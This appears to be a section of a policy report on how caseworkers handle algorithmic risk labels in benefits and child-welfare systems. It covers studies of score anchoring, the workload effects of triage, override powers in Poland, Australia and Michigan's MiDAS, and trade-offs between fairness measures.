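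Several US counties give child protection teams a score from 1 to 20 that ranks how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. The models draw mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. They leave out the new report, so a child with no history may get a low score even when a teacher has just reported a serious injury.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the risk score. Teams with access discussed each report and reached a first assessment before looking at the score, which should protect them from anchoring on it.

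The scores seem to have had little influence on decisions, and Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the two across the reports. When a score matched the team's view, caseworkers took it as confirmation and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. When it didn't match, they usually looked for reasons why the score was wrong. High scores changed only two decisions, and in both cases the team took a concern further after first deciding not to investigate.

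Scores in the middle had even less effect. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen showed the percentage of children at each score who were later removed from home, but the teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20 and so lost useful information. Another team gave little weight to an 8 because it seemed to be halfway between safe and dangerous. In fact, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and even at 20 the chance was 35%.

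Some of the caseworkers' objections were sound, such as that the model couldn't account for a new injury or a recent divorce. Other objections rested on guesses about the criteria. For example, caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but this model didn't use them. The screen showed a score without reasons, so a team could dismiss the score by attributing it to an input that hadn't affected it.

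The transcripts don't show whether the caseworkers were right to stand by their first assessments, because the study didn't follow the children afterwards. The teams also knew researchers were recording them. Still, the transcripts are direct evidence of what staff do with a score in a real meeting, and most of the time they checked whether it matched their own assessment.

#### Morning and afternoon meetings

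*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western US where a technical limitation created an accidental experiment: teams could see the algorithm's score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The county introduced the score in December 2021. The dataset has about 130,000 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, each for one child in one report, but the main tables of effects use only 6,845 observations.

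The score made little clear difference to how many reports the teams investigated overall. It mostly affected reports that the model rated as low or medium risk. For low-risk reports, the estimates imply that access to the score reduced the investigation rate by about 14 percentage points in a simple comparison and by about nine after adjusting for the supervisor, the date and the type of report. Some low-risk cases also moved from formal investigation to a less intrusive assessment. The score did not lead teams to investigate more high-risk reports, and its effects weakened over time even though staff consulted it more often.

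These estimates should be treated with caution. After the score was introduced, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was 11 in both groups. The two groups also saw different mixes of reports. Haim and Vaithianathan lacked reliable meeting times from before the score was introduced, so they couldn't establish whether the gap already existed. They describe a method that compares the change in the morning with the change in the afternoon, but later say that the unreliable times made this comparison impossible. Vaithianathan has also led the development of similar tools.

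The study's most useful result for screen design is that a red label may influence decisions beyond the score behind it. The screen sorted scores into five colour-coded categories, from green for very low risk to red for very high. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just below and just above each boundary, where the estimated risk is nearly the same. When the label changed from orange to red, teams were more likely to investigate and to choose the formal track. Most other boundaries had no such effect, and at the lowest one the investigation rate unexpectedly fell as the label rose from "very low" to "low", so colour doesn't reliably control decisions. A benefits agency that uses a red flag to mark a staffing cutoff should still expect some caseworkers to treat it as a warning about the household.

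#### Wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined whether call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, noticed when a technical fault produced incorrect scores. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) cites this as evidence that human experts partly make up for algorithmic glitches.

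A bad criterion is harder to catch than a glitch of this sort. A glitch can give a family with no apparent problems a score that conflicts with the rest of its file, whereas the 10% rule for mismatched incomes always produces a label that fits the file, because the figures really do differ.

#### When a score helped

Grimon and Mills ran a field experiment in another large Colorado county, with much more encouraging results. For 17 months from November 2020, the county chose at random which families' scores to make available. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

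Hospital visits for injuries fell by six percentage points, or 29%, among children whose teams had access to the score. The teams didn't investigate more families overall, so they must have been better at choosing which ones to investigate. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income halved. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children more often than other low-scoring children. With it, the rates were comparable.

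The hospital results come from 3,431 children reported in the first year. Grimon and Mills hadn't specified that restriction in advance, but they report that the main results also hold in the full sample.

The teams' notes suggest that the score helped caseworkers pay more attention to all the children in a household, to which adult had custody and to what was new in the report. The gains were largest in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills think that a ready summary of the family's history freed the team to concentrate on the new allegation, which was not an input to the model. Teams also identified high-scoring children who would later come to little harm, which suggests that automatically investigating every high score would have done little good.

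The trial is strong evidence that the score improved the teams' decisions, but weaker evidence that teams with the score decide better than the algorithm would alone. No group of families had an algorithm make the decision, so Grimon and Mills estimated the best results it could have achieved. The teams compared well with that estimate, but it is imprecise.

People added much more in the Colorado trial than in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, and the clearest difference between the two is the information they had. The Colorado teams had the new report, which the model lacked, while the European professionals saw the same facts as the model. The Colorado staff also knew what the model included, had contributed to the tool's design and had trained on examples of cases that the score should not decide.

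The Douglas County teams also had the new report and a very similar score, so a difference in information can't explain the contrast. Timing may explain part of it. In the Grimon and Mills trial, someone read the allegation aloud, the team looked at the score, and then the members deliberated until they agreed. In Douglas County, the team saw the score after it had formed its view. Training probably mattered too. Douglas County required three hours of it, but some caseworkers admitted they hadn't read the materials, and others didn't know which records the score used.

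The studies also measured different things. Eiermann and colleagues counted changed decisions in 207 reports, a sample that could easily miss a modest improvement in who gets investigated. They note that a larger trial in the same county found staff slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases when they had the score. None of these explanations is proven, because Grimon and Mills randomised access to the score but not the training, the timing or the information.

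A benefits office can most easily act on the difference in information. A caseworker who rereads payslips the software has already read is in much the same position as the European professionals. She may catch a misread date but can otherwise add little except her opinion of the applicant. A phone call to the cashier would give her information the software lacks.

### The Colorado unemployment trial

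Unemployment adjudicators already work by asking questions, and Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a system with Colorado's labour department that suggests what to ask. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* provides the most direct evidence from a benefits programme on how AI assistance changes a reviewer's work.

In the system's first step, a language model reads the claimant's and employer's accounts and lists topics to follow up, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift. In the second, the adjudicator picks topics or writes an instruction, and another model drafts questions that the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. The display resembles a flag with reasons, but it shows gaps in the evidence rather than a judgement about the claimant.

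Eight adjudicators worked through 200 old claims in which the worker had quit. They used the system in alternate weeks, and the researchers assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two with the system and two without. This produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight adjudicators rated the system as useful, six said they would use it regularly, and five rated its draft questions as very good or excellent. Only four thought it saved time, and the others were right to doubt it.

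| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average drafting time | 4 seconds shorter with AI (p = 0.8) |
| Questions per follow-up | 4.3 with AI, 3.8 without (p = 0.002) |
| Claims with a follow-up | 87% in both groups |
| Quality, with AI against without | No clear difference (p = 0.37) |
| Model alone against the original questions | Model preferred in 54%, original in 31%, tie in 14% (90 comparisons, p = 0.1) |
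| Trial drafts without AI against the original questions | Trial draft preferred in 56%, original in 26% (105 comparisons, p = 0.001) |

The four-second saving had a p-value of 0.8, which means that a difference at least that large would occur 80% of the time if the true difference were zero. It is therefore no evidence of a saving. The adjudicators said the system helped them move quickly through easy claims, but on complicated ones, editing the draft used up the time they had saved.

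The last two rows show why the choice of comparison matters. An agency that compared the model's questions only with those in its old files would have seen a promising but statistically weak result. But adjudicators working without AI also did better than the old files, and by a clearer margin. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may have been better than average, may have benefited from working without the pressure of a backlog and with the facts on one screen, or may have taken more care because they were in a study. Any of these could make a useless tool look good in a before-and-after comparison.

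Two adjudicators said the system often suggested topics they would have missed, and quality reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with AI (p < 0.001). Their drafts had been worse than their colleagues' without the system, but the gap disappeared when they used it. Closing that gap would be valuable in unemployment insurance, where a claimant's result can depend on who handles the file. But the result comes from two people, whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers, so another trial should test it before an agency relies on it.

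Magesh and colleagues expect the system to help more during a surge, when an office hires many inexperienced adjudicators. That is plausible, but there was no surge during the trial. The trial also measured the quality of questions, and better questions don't always lead to a correct decision. The models were small versions of Meta's Llama 3, which the researchers chose partly because claims data had to stay inside the state's secure system. Much stronger models are available now, so the trial is more useful as an example of how to run the comparison than as evidence of how good a current model's questions would be.

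### Hiding the label

An agency might avoid any bias from labels by not showing them to reviewers. The UK's benefits department withholds them when it refers cases from its fraud model for Universal Credit advances. A caseworker who doesn't know that software chose a file can't anchor on its score or defer to its flag, so her decision is an independent check on the label.

A caseworker who isn't shown why a file was flagged loses the chance to notice that the criterion is bad. Suppose the 10% income rule sends 400 files a month to 20 caseworkers, and 350 of them have nothing wrong. Each caseworker gets 20 of these files mixed in with her other work and clears 17 or 18, which look to her like ordinary sound applications. If the screen had given the reason, she would have learned within weeks that the rule keeps catching shop workers whose hours have changed, and she could have told someone.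 But she might also have started to clear every file flagged for income, including the two or three a month with real mistakes.

Canada's visa system is a useful comparison from outside public benefits. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how the immigration department uses an algorithm to sort overseas applications for temporary resident visas by risk level, which affects the order of processing. If officers see the result of such sorting without the rules behind it, they know enough to be wary of an applicant in a high-risk group but can't tell whether a past refusal or a crude rule about travel history put the applicant there.

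The department also uses a separate tool, Chinook, which condenses visa files into simplified views. Das and colleagues report complaints from lawyers and advocates that officers sometimes relied on the condensed information instead of the full application, and that refusals seemed generic. The department says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. But a summary can still affect a decision, for example by leaving out a letter that explains an unusual bank balance. If a benefits agency hides risk labels from caseworkers but gives them summaries, those summaries can still influence their decisions.

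One way around the dilemma is to show the caseworker the label and its reasons only after she has read the file and recorded a provisional decision. She can then change her mind, and the agency keeps both decisions. Douglas County's experience suggests that she seldom will, so this order protects her independence better than it corrects her mistakes. She still learns which criterion caused the file to be routed to her and can object to it. For the blind stage to work, the queue must also include unflagged files, because staff who receive only flagged files will soon work out what those files have in common.

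The agency could also show caseworkers the facts without the risk score. A note such as "Wage record covers July to September, payslips cover October" gives the caseworker something to check without labelling the household as risky. The agency can still use the score to order the queue. Some labels do need to be shown. For example, the UK department's red flag on urgent journal messages only works if case managers can see it, because it is meant to get them to read those messages sooner.

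An agency can test which screen works best for its own staff. Colorado's trial needed only eight adjudicators and 200 old claims, and the same design could compare a score, a flag without reasons, a flag with reasons and no label by changing the screen each week. Some files should have labels that the agency knows are wrong, so that the test shows whether caseworkers can tell when to disagree with the software, not just how often they agree with it.

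## Workload and the power to overrule a label

A caseworker who notices that a label is wrong still needs time to check it and authority to change it. Triage can take away that time without anyone deciding to, because it changes the mix of cases she handles.

### The cases that are left

Suppose 80 of every 100 applications are easy and take a caseworker 15 minutes each, while the other 20 are hard and take 90 minutes each. The average is 30 minutes, so an office whose caseworkers each have 30 hours a week for casework sets a weekly target of 60 cases per caseworker. The office then opens a fast track that settles 72 of the 80 easy cases.

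| Per 100 applications | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases for staff | 80 | 8 |
| Hard cases for staff | 20 | 20 |
| Staff hours needed | 50 | 32 |
| Average minutes per case | 30 | 69 |
| Cases a caseworker can finish in a week | 60 | 26 |

The fast track removes 72% of the cases but only 36% of the work. If the office keeps its old target and caseworkers still spend 15 minutes on each easy case, they have 36 minutes for each hard case, which needs 90. Cutting staff in proportion to the number of cases would have the same effect.

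Error rates become misleading too. Suppose caseworkers make mistakes in 2% of easy cases and 15% of hard ones. When the fast track opens, their overall error rate rises from 4.6% to about 11% because a larger share of their cases is hard, even though they are as accurate as before on each type. A manager who compares that figure with the fast track's error rate may conclude that people are less reliable and automate more.

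Caseworkers who see only flagged files also lose the ordinary files they need for comparison. Handling every kind of application from shop workers teaches a caseworker how often their hours change from one quarter to the next. Without that experience, she can't tell whether the cashier's 19% mismatch is unusual. She might become suspicious of everyone with irregular wages, or clear so many false referrals that she stops looking closely.

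The workload arithmetic is certain once an office knows how long its own cases take. It should collect those timings before the fast track opens, while staff still have enough easy cases to time. Claims about the effects on judgement rest mostly on argument. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument that automation leaves operators with the hardest tasks while depriving them of the practice that keeps them skilled.

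AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation* summarises a three-year ethnographic project in eight European countries. It reports that new systems often bring caseworkers extra tasks and stress, and that many caseworkers lose specialist knowledge. The summary gives no figures, and it doesn't separate the effects of routing from those of the reorganisations that often come with new software.

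### What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

Much of the research on reviewers concerns cognitive limitations such as automation bias, a focus noted in *How context matters* (2025), a *Journal of European Social Policy* article on frontline staff who oversee automated welfare decisions. But a caseworker with excellent judgement can still fail to catch errors if her job gives her no chance to use that judgement.

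Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, set out what the job should include. They wrote the guidance for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports advocates for claimants. They drew on a workshop, existing research and experience of challenging these systems. They acknowledge that research hasn't settled which forms of oversight work in benefits, so their conditions are better read as minimum requirements than as a guarantee of effective oversight.

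The other conditions achieve little if staff lack the authority to change a result. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to state whether staff can replace a result entirely or only adjust it by a certain margin. Suppose an algorithm gives a disabled man 20 hours of home care a week and a nurse finds that he needs 40. If she can adjust the result by only 10%, he gets at most 22 hours.

The reviewer also needs enough time, the full case file, and a way to contact the claimant. The guidance recommends that agencies estimate the cost of oversight before they buy a system, since it will probably offset some of the expected savings. In the example above, the agency would have to pay for 69 minutes per case rather than 30.

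Training is the least certain condition. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say it isn't clear what training should contain, so they advise agencies to monitor whether their training works. They also want it to continue after launch, because staff can come to rely on the software more as they get used to it.

Finally, reviewers must not face penalties or extra work for disagreeing with a label. The guidance warns against rewarding speed, and small amounts of extra work can matter as much as formal discipline. If accepting a label takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, a caseworker with 36 minutes for a 90-minute case has a strong reason to accept it. The agency needs to know why staff disagree, but it could ask for one line of reasons whether they accept or reject the label.

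Even a reviewer with these advantages shouldn't have to correct the same mistake repeatedly. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a system that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. They want senior staff to correct the system instead of relying on frontline staff to adjust each result.

### Three override arrangements

An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from a label or recommendation. Poland, Australia and Michigan have given staff very different powers to override.

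| System | Label | Staff's power over it |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling of unemployed people | One of three profiles, which set the help available | Could change the profile |
| Australia's aged-care assessment tool | Funding level and priority for home care | Can change the answers, but not the resulting level |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Fraud finding | None in most cases, some in the rest |

#### Poland

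From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles with a computer-scored questionnaire. People in the third profile, whom the system rated as furthest from finding work, could get very little help. Counsellors could change a profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz of the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. The research group AlgorithmWatch later reported that counsellors lacked time to consider the details, feared their supervisors' reaction or believed the process was objective.

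In June 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, specified the data it used. The ruling didn't settle whether a power that staff almost never use counts as oversight. The government abolished profiling in 2019.

#### Australia

Australian assessors have less power than the Polish counsellors had. They interview older people who need help at home and enter the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has used those answers to set each person's funding level. The program provides care rather than cash, but the funding level works like other labels of need.

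The software has an override function, but that is poor evidence of what staff have authority to do. According to instructions that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, assessors may use it to recommend certain short-term services or residential care. They should not use it to change someone's ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. The department's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026) also has sections on editing a recommended classification and disagreeing with recommendations.

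The same freedom of information release includes a review by the consultancy Taylor Fry of data from the tool's trial, which collected 22,002 assessments in 2023. Taylor Fry considered it prudent to run a funding classification for a period before letting it affect funding, and said the possibility of a human making the final decision was an important consideration in its opinion. The review did not examine whether the system was good enough to operate without that person. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override.

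Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that people assessed under the new system have made 989 requests for review since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June the department had finalised 606. It had upheld 92 of the original decisions and changed or set aside 132 (59% of these 224 decisions). Most of the other requests had been withdrawn or had no legal standing. The 59% isn't the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review usually have a reason to think something is wrong. The government also expects about half a million assessments this year, so the 989 requests are very weak evidence about the rest.

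The best argument for restricting overrides is fairness between claimants. If assessors can raise funding levels freely, an older person's care may depend on which assessor visits, and a generous assessor uses money that someone else is waiting for. The department defends standardisation on these grounds. *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (The Weekly Times, 2026) also quotes the aged care minister, Sam Rae, as saying that the median wait for an assessment has fallen to under a month, from as long as ten months under the old system.

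But the department could speed up assessments and still allow overrides. It could record the reason for each one and look for assessors whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, recommended in October 2026 that officials be able to substitute a decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the investigation didn't test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or how often they were wrong. The case for an override therefore rests on the need to remedy some errors, not on evidence that errors are common.

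The government has declined to adopt a broad override but has legislated a narrower route, due to start on 11 January 2027, for people whose complex conditions the tool can't assess properly. An assessor can advise that the tool is unsuitable, and if a department official accepts this advice, the person gets a different clinical assessment. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has since called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. As of early December, assessors still can't change an ongoing home-support level.

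The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes a change that lets assessors reopen and amend an assessment. This helps when an answer was wrong. When the answers are right but the funding level is too low, it creates a bad incentive, because an assessor can get the person more care only by recording her as frailer than she is. The department then loses the evidence that its algorithm gave a poor result, and its data become less accurate.

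#### Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency removed staff from many decisions. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could find that a claimant had committed fraud and impose a penalty with no human decision. In other cases, the system started the process and then referred the case to an investigator.

The state re-examined some of these fraud findings and found 93% of those wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The review covered 22,427 computer-only cases (Associated Press, 2017), so roughly 20,900 findings were wrong. The state then reviewed the rest, and Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had not appealed.

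| Who made the original finding | Cases | Reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The comparison doesn't show that investigators cut the error rate from 85% to 44%. The software may have sent them stronger cases to begin with. The table also includes only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it omits claimants whom investigators cleared. Investigators may therefore have stopped many more false accusations than these figures suggest.

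The 44% does show that people failed to catch thousands of wrong findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the cases as involving both agency staff and contact with the claimant, which would be more than a formal sign-off.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) helps explain why staff involvement wasn't enough. It covers 14,454 cases in which staff had some involvement, 6,872 of which the agency had reversed. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter.

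Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and then claimed benefits. Spread over 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed to have no wages. The cashier had the same problem, but this woman also faces a fraud penalty. The agency averaged wages this way until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so an investigator who checked the file by the agency's method would have confirmed the accusation. Without the reversals for averaging, the reversal rate in these cases would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%.

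According to the state's final account, most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended fraud. The state also reversed averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, so some reversals reflect missing evidence rather than proof of innocence. The fraud findings were still wrong, because the agency had penalised people without evidence that could support the charge.

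The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The court did not give final approval to a $20 million settlement in the class action *Bauserman v. State of Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency* until 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people share the settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

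### Reading a low override rate

Counsellors in Poland overruled 0.58% of the computer's labels. This suggests that they deferred to the computer, but a very accurate system would also produce a low rate.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong labels that staff overturn | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong labels that remain | 0 | 180 |

Office A has good software and alert reviewers. Office B has poor software, and its reviewers miss nine out of ten mistakes. The override rate can't distinguish them because it combines three quantities:

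override rate = w × c + (1 − w) × u

Here w is the share of labels that are wrong, c is the share of wrong labels that reviewers overturn, and u is the share of correct labels that they overturn by mistake. A high override rate may mean that the labels are often wrong, or that reviewers are replacing correct ones with their own prejudices.

To estimate w, the agency can have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the labels. To estimate c, it can test staff with deliberately wrong labels, or look back at a period when the software malfunctioned, as researchers did in Allegheny County.

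Ordinary management data can also help. If reviewers spend five minutes on cases that need 90, they probably aren't examining them. If overrides fall whenever the queue grows, although the software and the mix of cases haven't changed, workload is a likely cause. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise senior staff to investigate any sudden drop in overrides. The agency should also compare reviewers who receive similar cases, since an average override rate of 2% could come from one person who overturns many labels and nine who overturn none.

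Staff sometimes reject a result without formally overriding it. An Australian assessor may amend an answer to get a different funding level, or a counsellor may repeat a question until the answer produces the profile she wants. A count of overrides would not include either case. Agencies therefore need to record any changes staff make to inputs after seeing the result, along with the reasons.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

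Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring a person to check an algorithm can make matters worse. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, which leaves an agency free to use a bad algorithm as long as someone approves the results.

His argument begins with evidence that people usually can't provide the oversight these policies require, such as spotting a system's mistakes. If that is right, the required check offers little protection but still makes the system look safe. Governments then adopt algorithms they would otherwise have had to reject or repair. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the frontline employee who had the final say.

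In Australia's aged-care assessments, a person collects the answers but can't change the funding level they produce. Rae gave false reassurance by saying there had "always been human oversight" of the tool because a person carries out every assessment. It is less clear whether caseworkers take the blame for a tool's errors. After the MiDAS errors came to light, Michigan reassigned the head of its unemployment agency, not a caseworker, though most of the cases had no caseworker to blame. The risk of a caseworker being blamed is greater in an office where one person signs 1,000 decisions but has time to examine only 100.

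Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which would not ban algorithms or remove people from decisions. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that any proposed human check works. If the algorithm is untrustworthy or unsuited to the decision, adding a reviewer would not make it acceptable. The agency would then publish its justification and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

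One reply is that newer evidence on reviewers is less negative. In the Colorado child-protection trial, published after Green's article, teams made better decisions with a score than without one. This suggests that good working conditions can make review worthwhile, though it doesn't justify a policy that simply requires a human somewhere in the process. Review under those conditions would pass Green's test, since it has evidence behind it.

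Public approval also has limits. Agencies often change thresholds and matching rules, and few people will attend a hearing about whether an income mismatch should count at 10% or 15%. Australia's new Aged Care Act went through Parliament, yet Liao reports that the government didn't consult providers or consumer advocates before removing the assessors' override. Green could fairly answer that he has a different kind of review in mind, but the case shows that people can miss a decisive detail in a large public reform.

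The most important objection to approval in advance is that it can't uncover facts about a particular claimant. In Michigan's May 2017 figures, 15% of reversals followed new information from the claimant and another 7.5% relied on information that had arrived after the original decision, so somebody had to look at those files. But 72% of reversals came from averaging wages, and to justify that method in writing, the agency would have had to explain how a quarterly total could show which weeks a person had worked.

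## Whether some groups are sent to review more often

Michigan's wage averaging led to false accusations against people with unstable work, who had started or lost a job partway through a quarter, even though the rule didn't mention them. It did no harm to people who earned the same amount every week. Many routing criteria have uneven effects like this. An agency can look for such effects by comparing groups of claimants, but it can reach opposite conclusions depending on which numbers it compares.

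### Three ways to compare groups

The referral rate is the share of a group's cases that the system sends to full review. Precision is the share of those referrals in which the review confirms the suspected problem. The false-referral rate is the share of people with nothing wrong whom the system refers. A manager who wants to use staff time well will care most about precision. The false-referral rate matters more to an honest claimant because it is her chance of being reviewed needlessly.

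Suppose a tool flags 60% of faulty cases and 10% of sound ones in each of two groups. The groups differ only in the share of their cases that are faulty.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases with a fault | 50 | 150 |
| Faulty cases referred | 30 | 90 |
| Sound cases referred | 95 | 85 |
| Referral rate | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Precision | 24% | 51% |
| False-referral rate | 10% | 10% |

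Honest people in both groups are equally likely to be wrongly referred. But the tool refers people in group B more often, and those referrals are about twice as likely to be correct as referrals in the other group.

The agency could refer both groups at the same rate by reviewing 150 cases from each. Suppose the 25 cases it adds from group A contain three faults, and the 25 it drops from group B contained eight. Staff now find 115 faults instead of 120. The false-referral rate rises to 12.3% in group A and falls to 8% in group B, so honest people in the two groups are no longer equally likely to be sent to review.

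No choice of threshold removes this conflict, as a short equation shows:

referral rate × (1 − precision) = (1 − b) × false-referral rate

As before, b is the share of a group's cases that contain a fault. Each side gives the group's false referrals as a share of all its cases. If two groups have the same referral rate and the same precision, their left-hand sides are equal, so their false-referral rates can match only if b is also the same or the tool makes no false referrals. Chouldechova derived a related result for criminal risk scores in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score with the same precision in both can't also have the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate in both.

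An agency therefore has to choose which inequality to accept. But it shouldn't be quick to attribute unequal referrals to different underlying fault rates, because it seldom knows those rates. The selective labels problem inflates the count of faults for any group that staff have always reviewed heavily.

### What a review costs someone with nothing wrong

For the cashier, a review might mean an evening spent looking for payslips, an hour on hold and an unpaid morning at the benefits office. If her payments stop during the review, she may also be unable to pay her rent.

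*Risky business*, Stevens's article for the Child Poverty Action Group, describes UK claimants who went without benefit for months after DWP flagged them as a high fraud risk. One MP had heard from 29 constituents with suspended Universal Credit payments. DWP decided to stop automatic suspensions. Michael Clarke of the charity Turn2us called this a "positive step" in Big Issue, but was still concerned about the pressure on claimants to respond quickly to investigators.

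DWP also checks existing claims through a programme called Targeted Case Review, which will reach millions of people in the coming years. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and concluded that the programme raises significant questions about fair process. So few interviews can show what kinds of harm occur but not how common they are.

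Repeated reviews can do more damage than a single one. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose claim DWP opened or reopened for review four times between August 2024 and November 2026. DWP is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews, but one began less than three months after the previous one ended. Her doctor had told DWP that she was a suicide risk, and later reported that the woman believed the reviews were damaging her mental health.

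The first review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000, so she isn't a simple example of an innocent claimant, although a complaints body later found that DWP had given her wrong advice about service charges on her flat. There is also no evidence that a model selected her. But her case shows why an agency should count reviews per person as well as the share of people it reviews. Two groups can have the same yearly referral rate while one contains many more people who are reviewed repeatedly.

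### Labels that burden groups they don't mention

A complexity label can send disabled, self-employed or migrant claimants to review even if disability, employment status and nationality are not inputs. A self-employed plumber's income and expenses change every month. A disabled applicant may need to document care costs or medical details that don't arise in other claims. Someone who recently moved to the country has a shorter wage history, and different offices may have spelled her name differently.

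Suppose a system refers applicants for review whenever they lack 12 months of wage records. If 50 of 1,000 long-settled applicants and 120 of 200 recent arrivals lack them, the rule refers 5% of the long-settled applicants and 60% of the recent arrivals. Deleting nationality from the database wouldn't change either figure.

The rule may still have a good purpose, since the agency needs some evidence of income, but it doesn't need to fully investigate each newcomer. If three recent payslips are enough to decide the claim, the agency can accept them at the start and keep most of the 120 out of the review queue.

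In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published its analysis of source code from the scoring system of France's national family benefits agency. The group found that receiving the disabled adults' allowance while working was among the factors that raised a person's risk score most. A plausible innocent explanation is that people who combine the allowance with wages have to report changing income and so have more chances to make a mistake, but disabled people still attract more suspicion when they take a job.

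### The UK model for Universal Credit advances

The UK has published unusually detailed figures on who gets referred by the model that DWP runs on requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to new claimants. By the end of 2019, DWP had identified 97,780 suspected cases of fraud in these requests. The usual estimate of the loss, £98 million to £147 million, is that number multiplied by an assumed £1,000 or £1,500 per advance, according to DWP's data protection assessment of the model.

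The model was trained on the outcomes of past requests. It sorts new ones into high risk and low risk, and staff check the high-risk ones before payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, describes the safeguards. DWP hides the model's rating and role from staff and adds some low-risk requests to the queue, chosen at random as part of a control sample. A person reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve the advance. Anyone refused can ask again, and DWP decides the underlying Universal Credit claim separately.

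This is a careful design, and the low-risk requests give staff a reason not to treat every file as suspect. But it doesn't protect claimants from a reviewer's prejudices.

#### From ratios to false referrals

DWP used two ratios to compare each group with a comparator group. The referral ratio compares how often the model referred each group, and the correct-referral ratio compares the share of those referrals that were correct. For age, DWP used people aged 35 to 44, who made the most requests, as the comparator group.

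Neither ratio shows how often each group's honest members face a check, but the two can be combined to estimate it:

false-referral ratio = referral ratio × (1 − correct-referral ratio × p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the comparator's precision. DWP's tables contain only ratios, so p has to be assumed.

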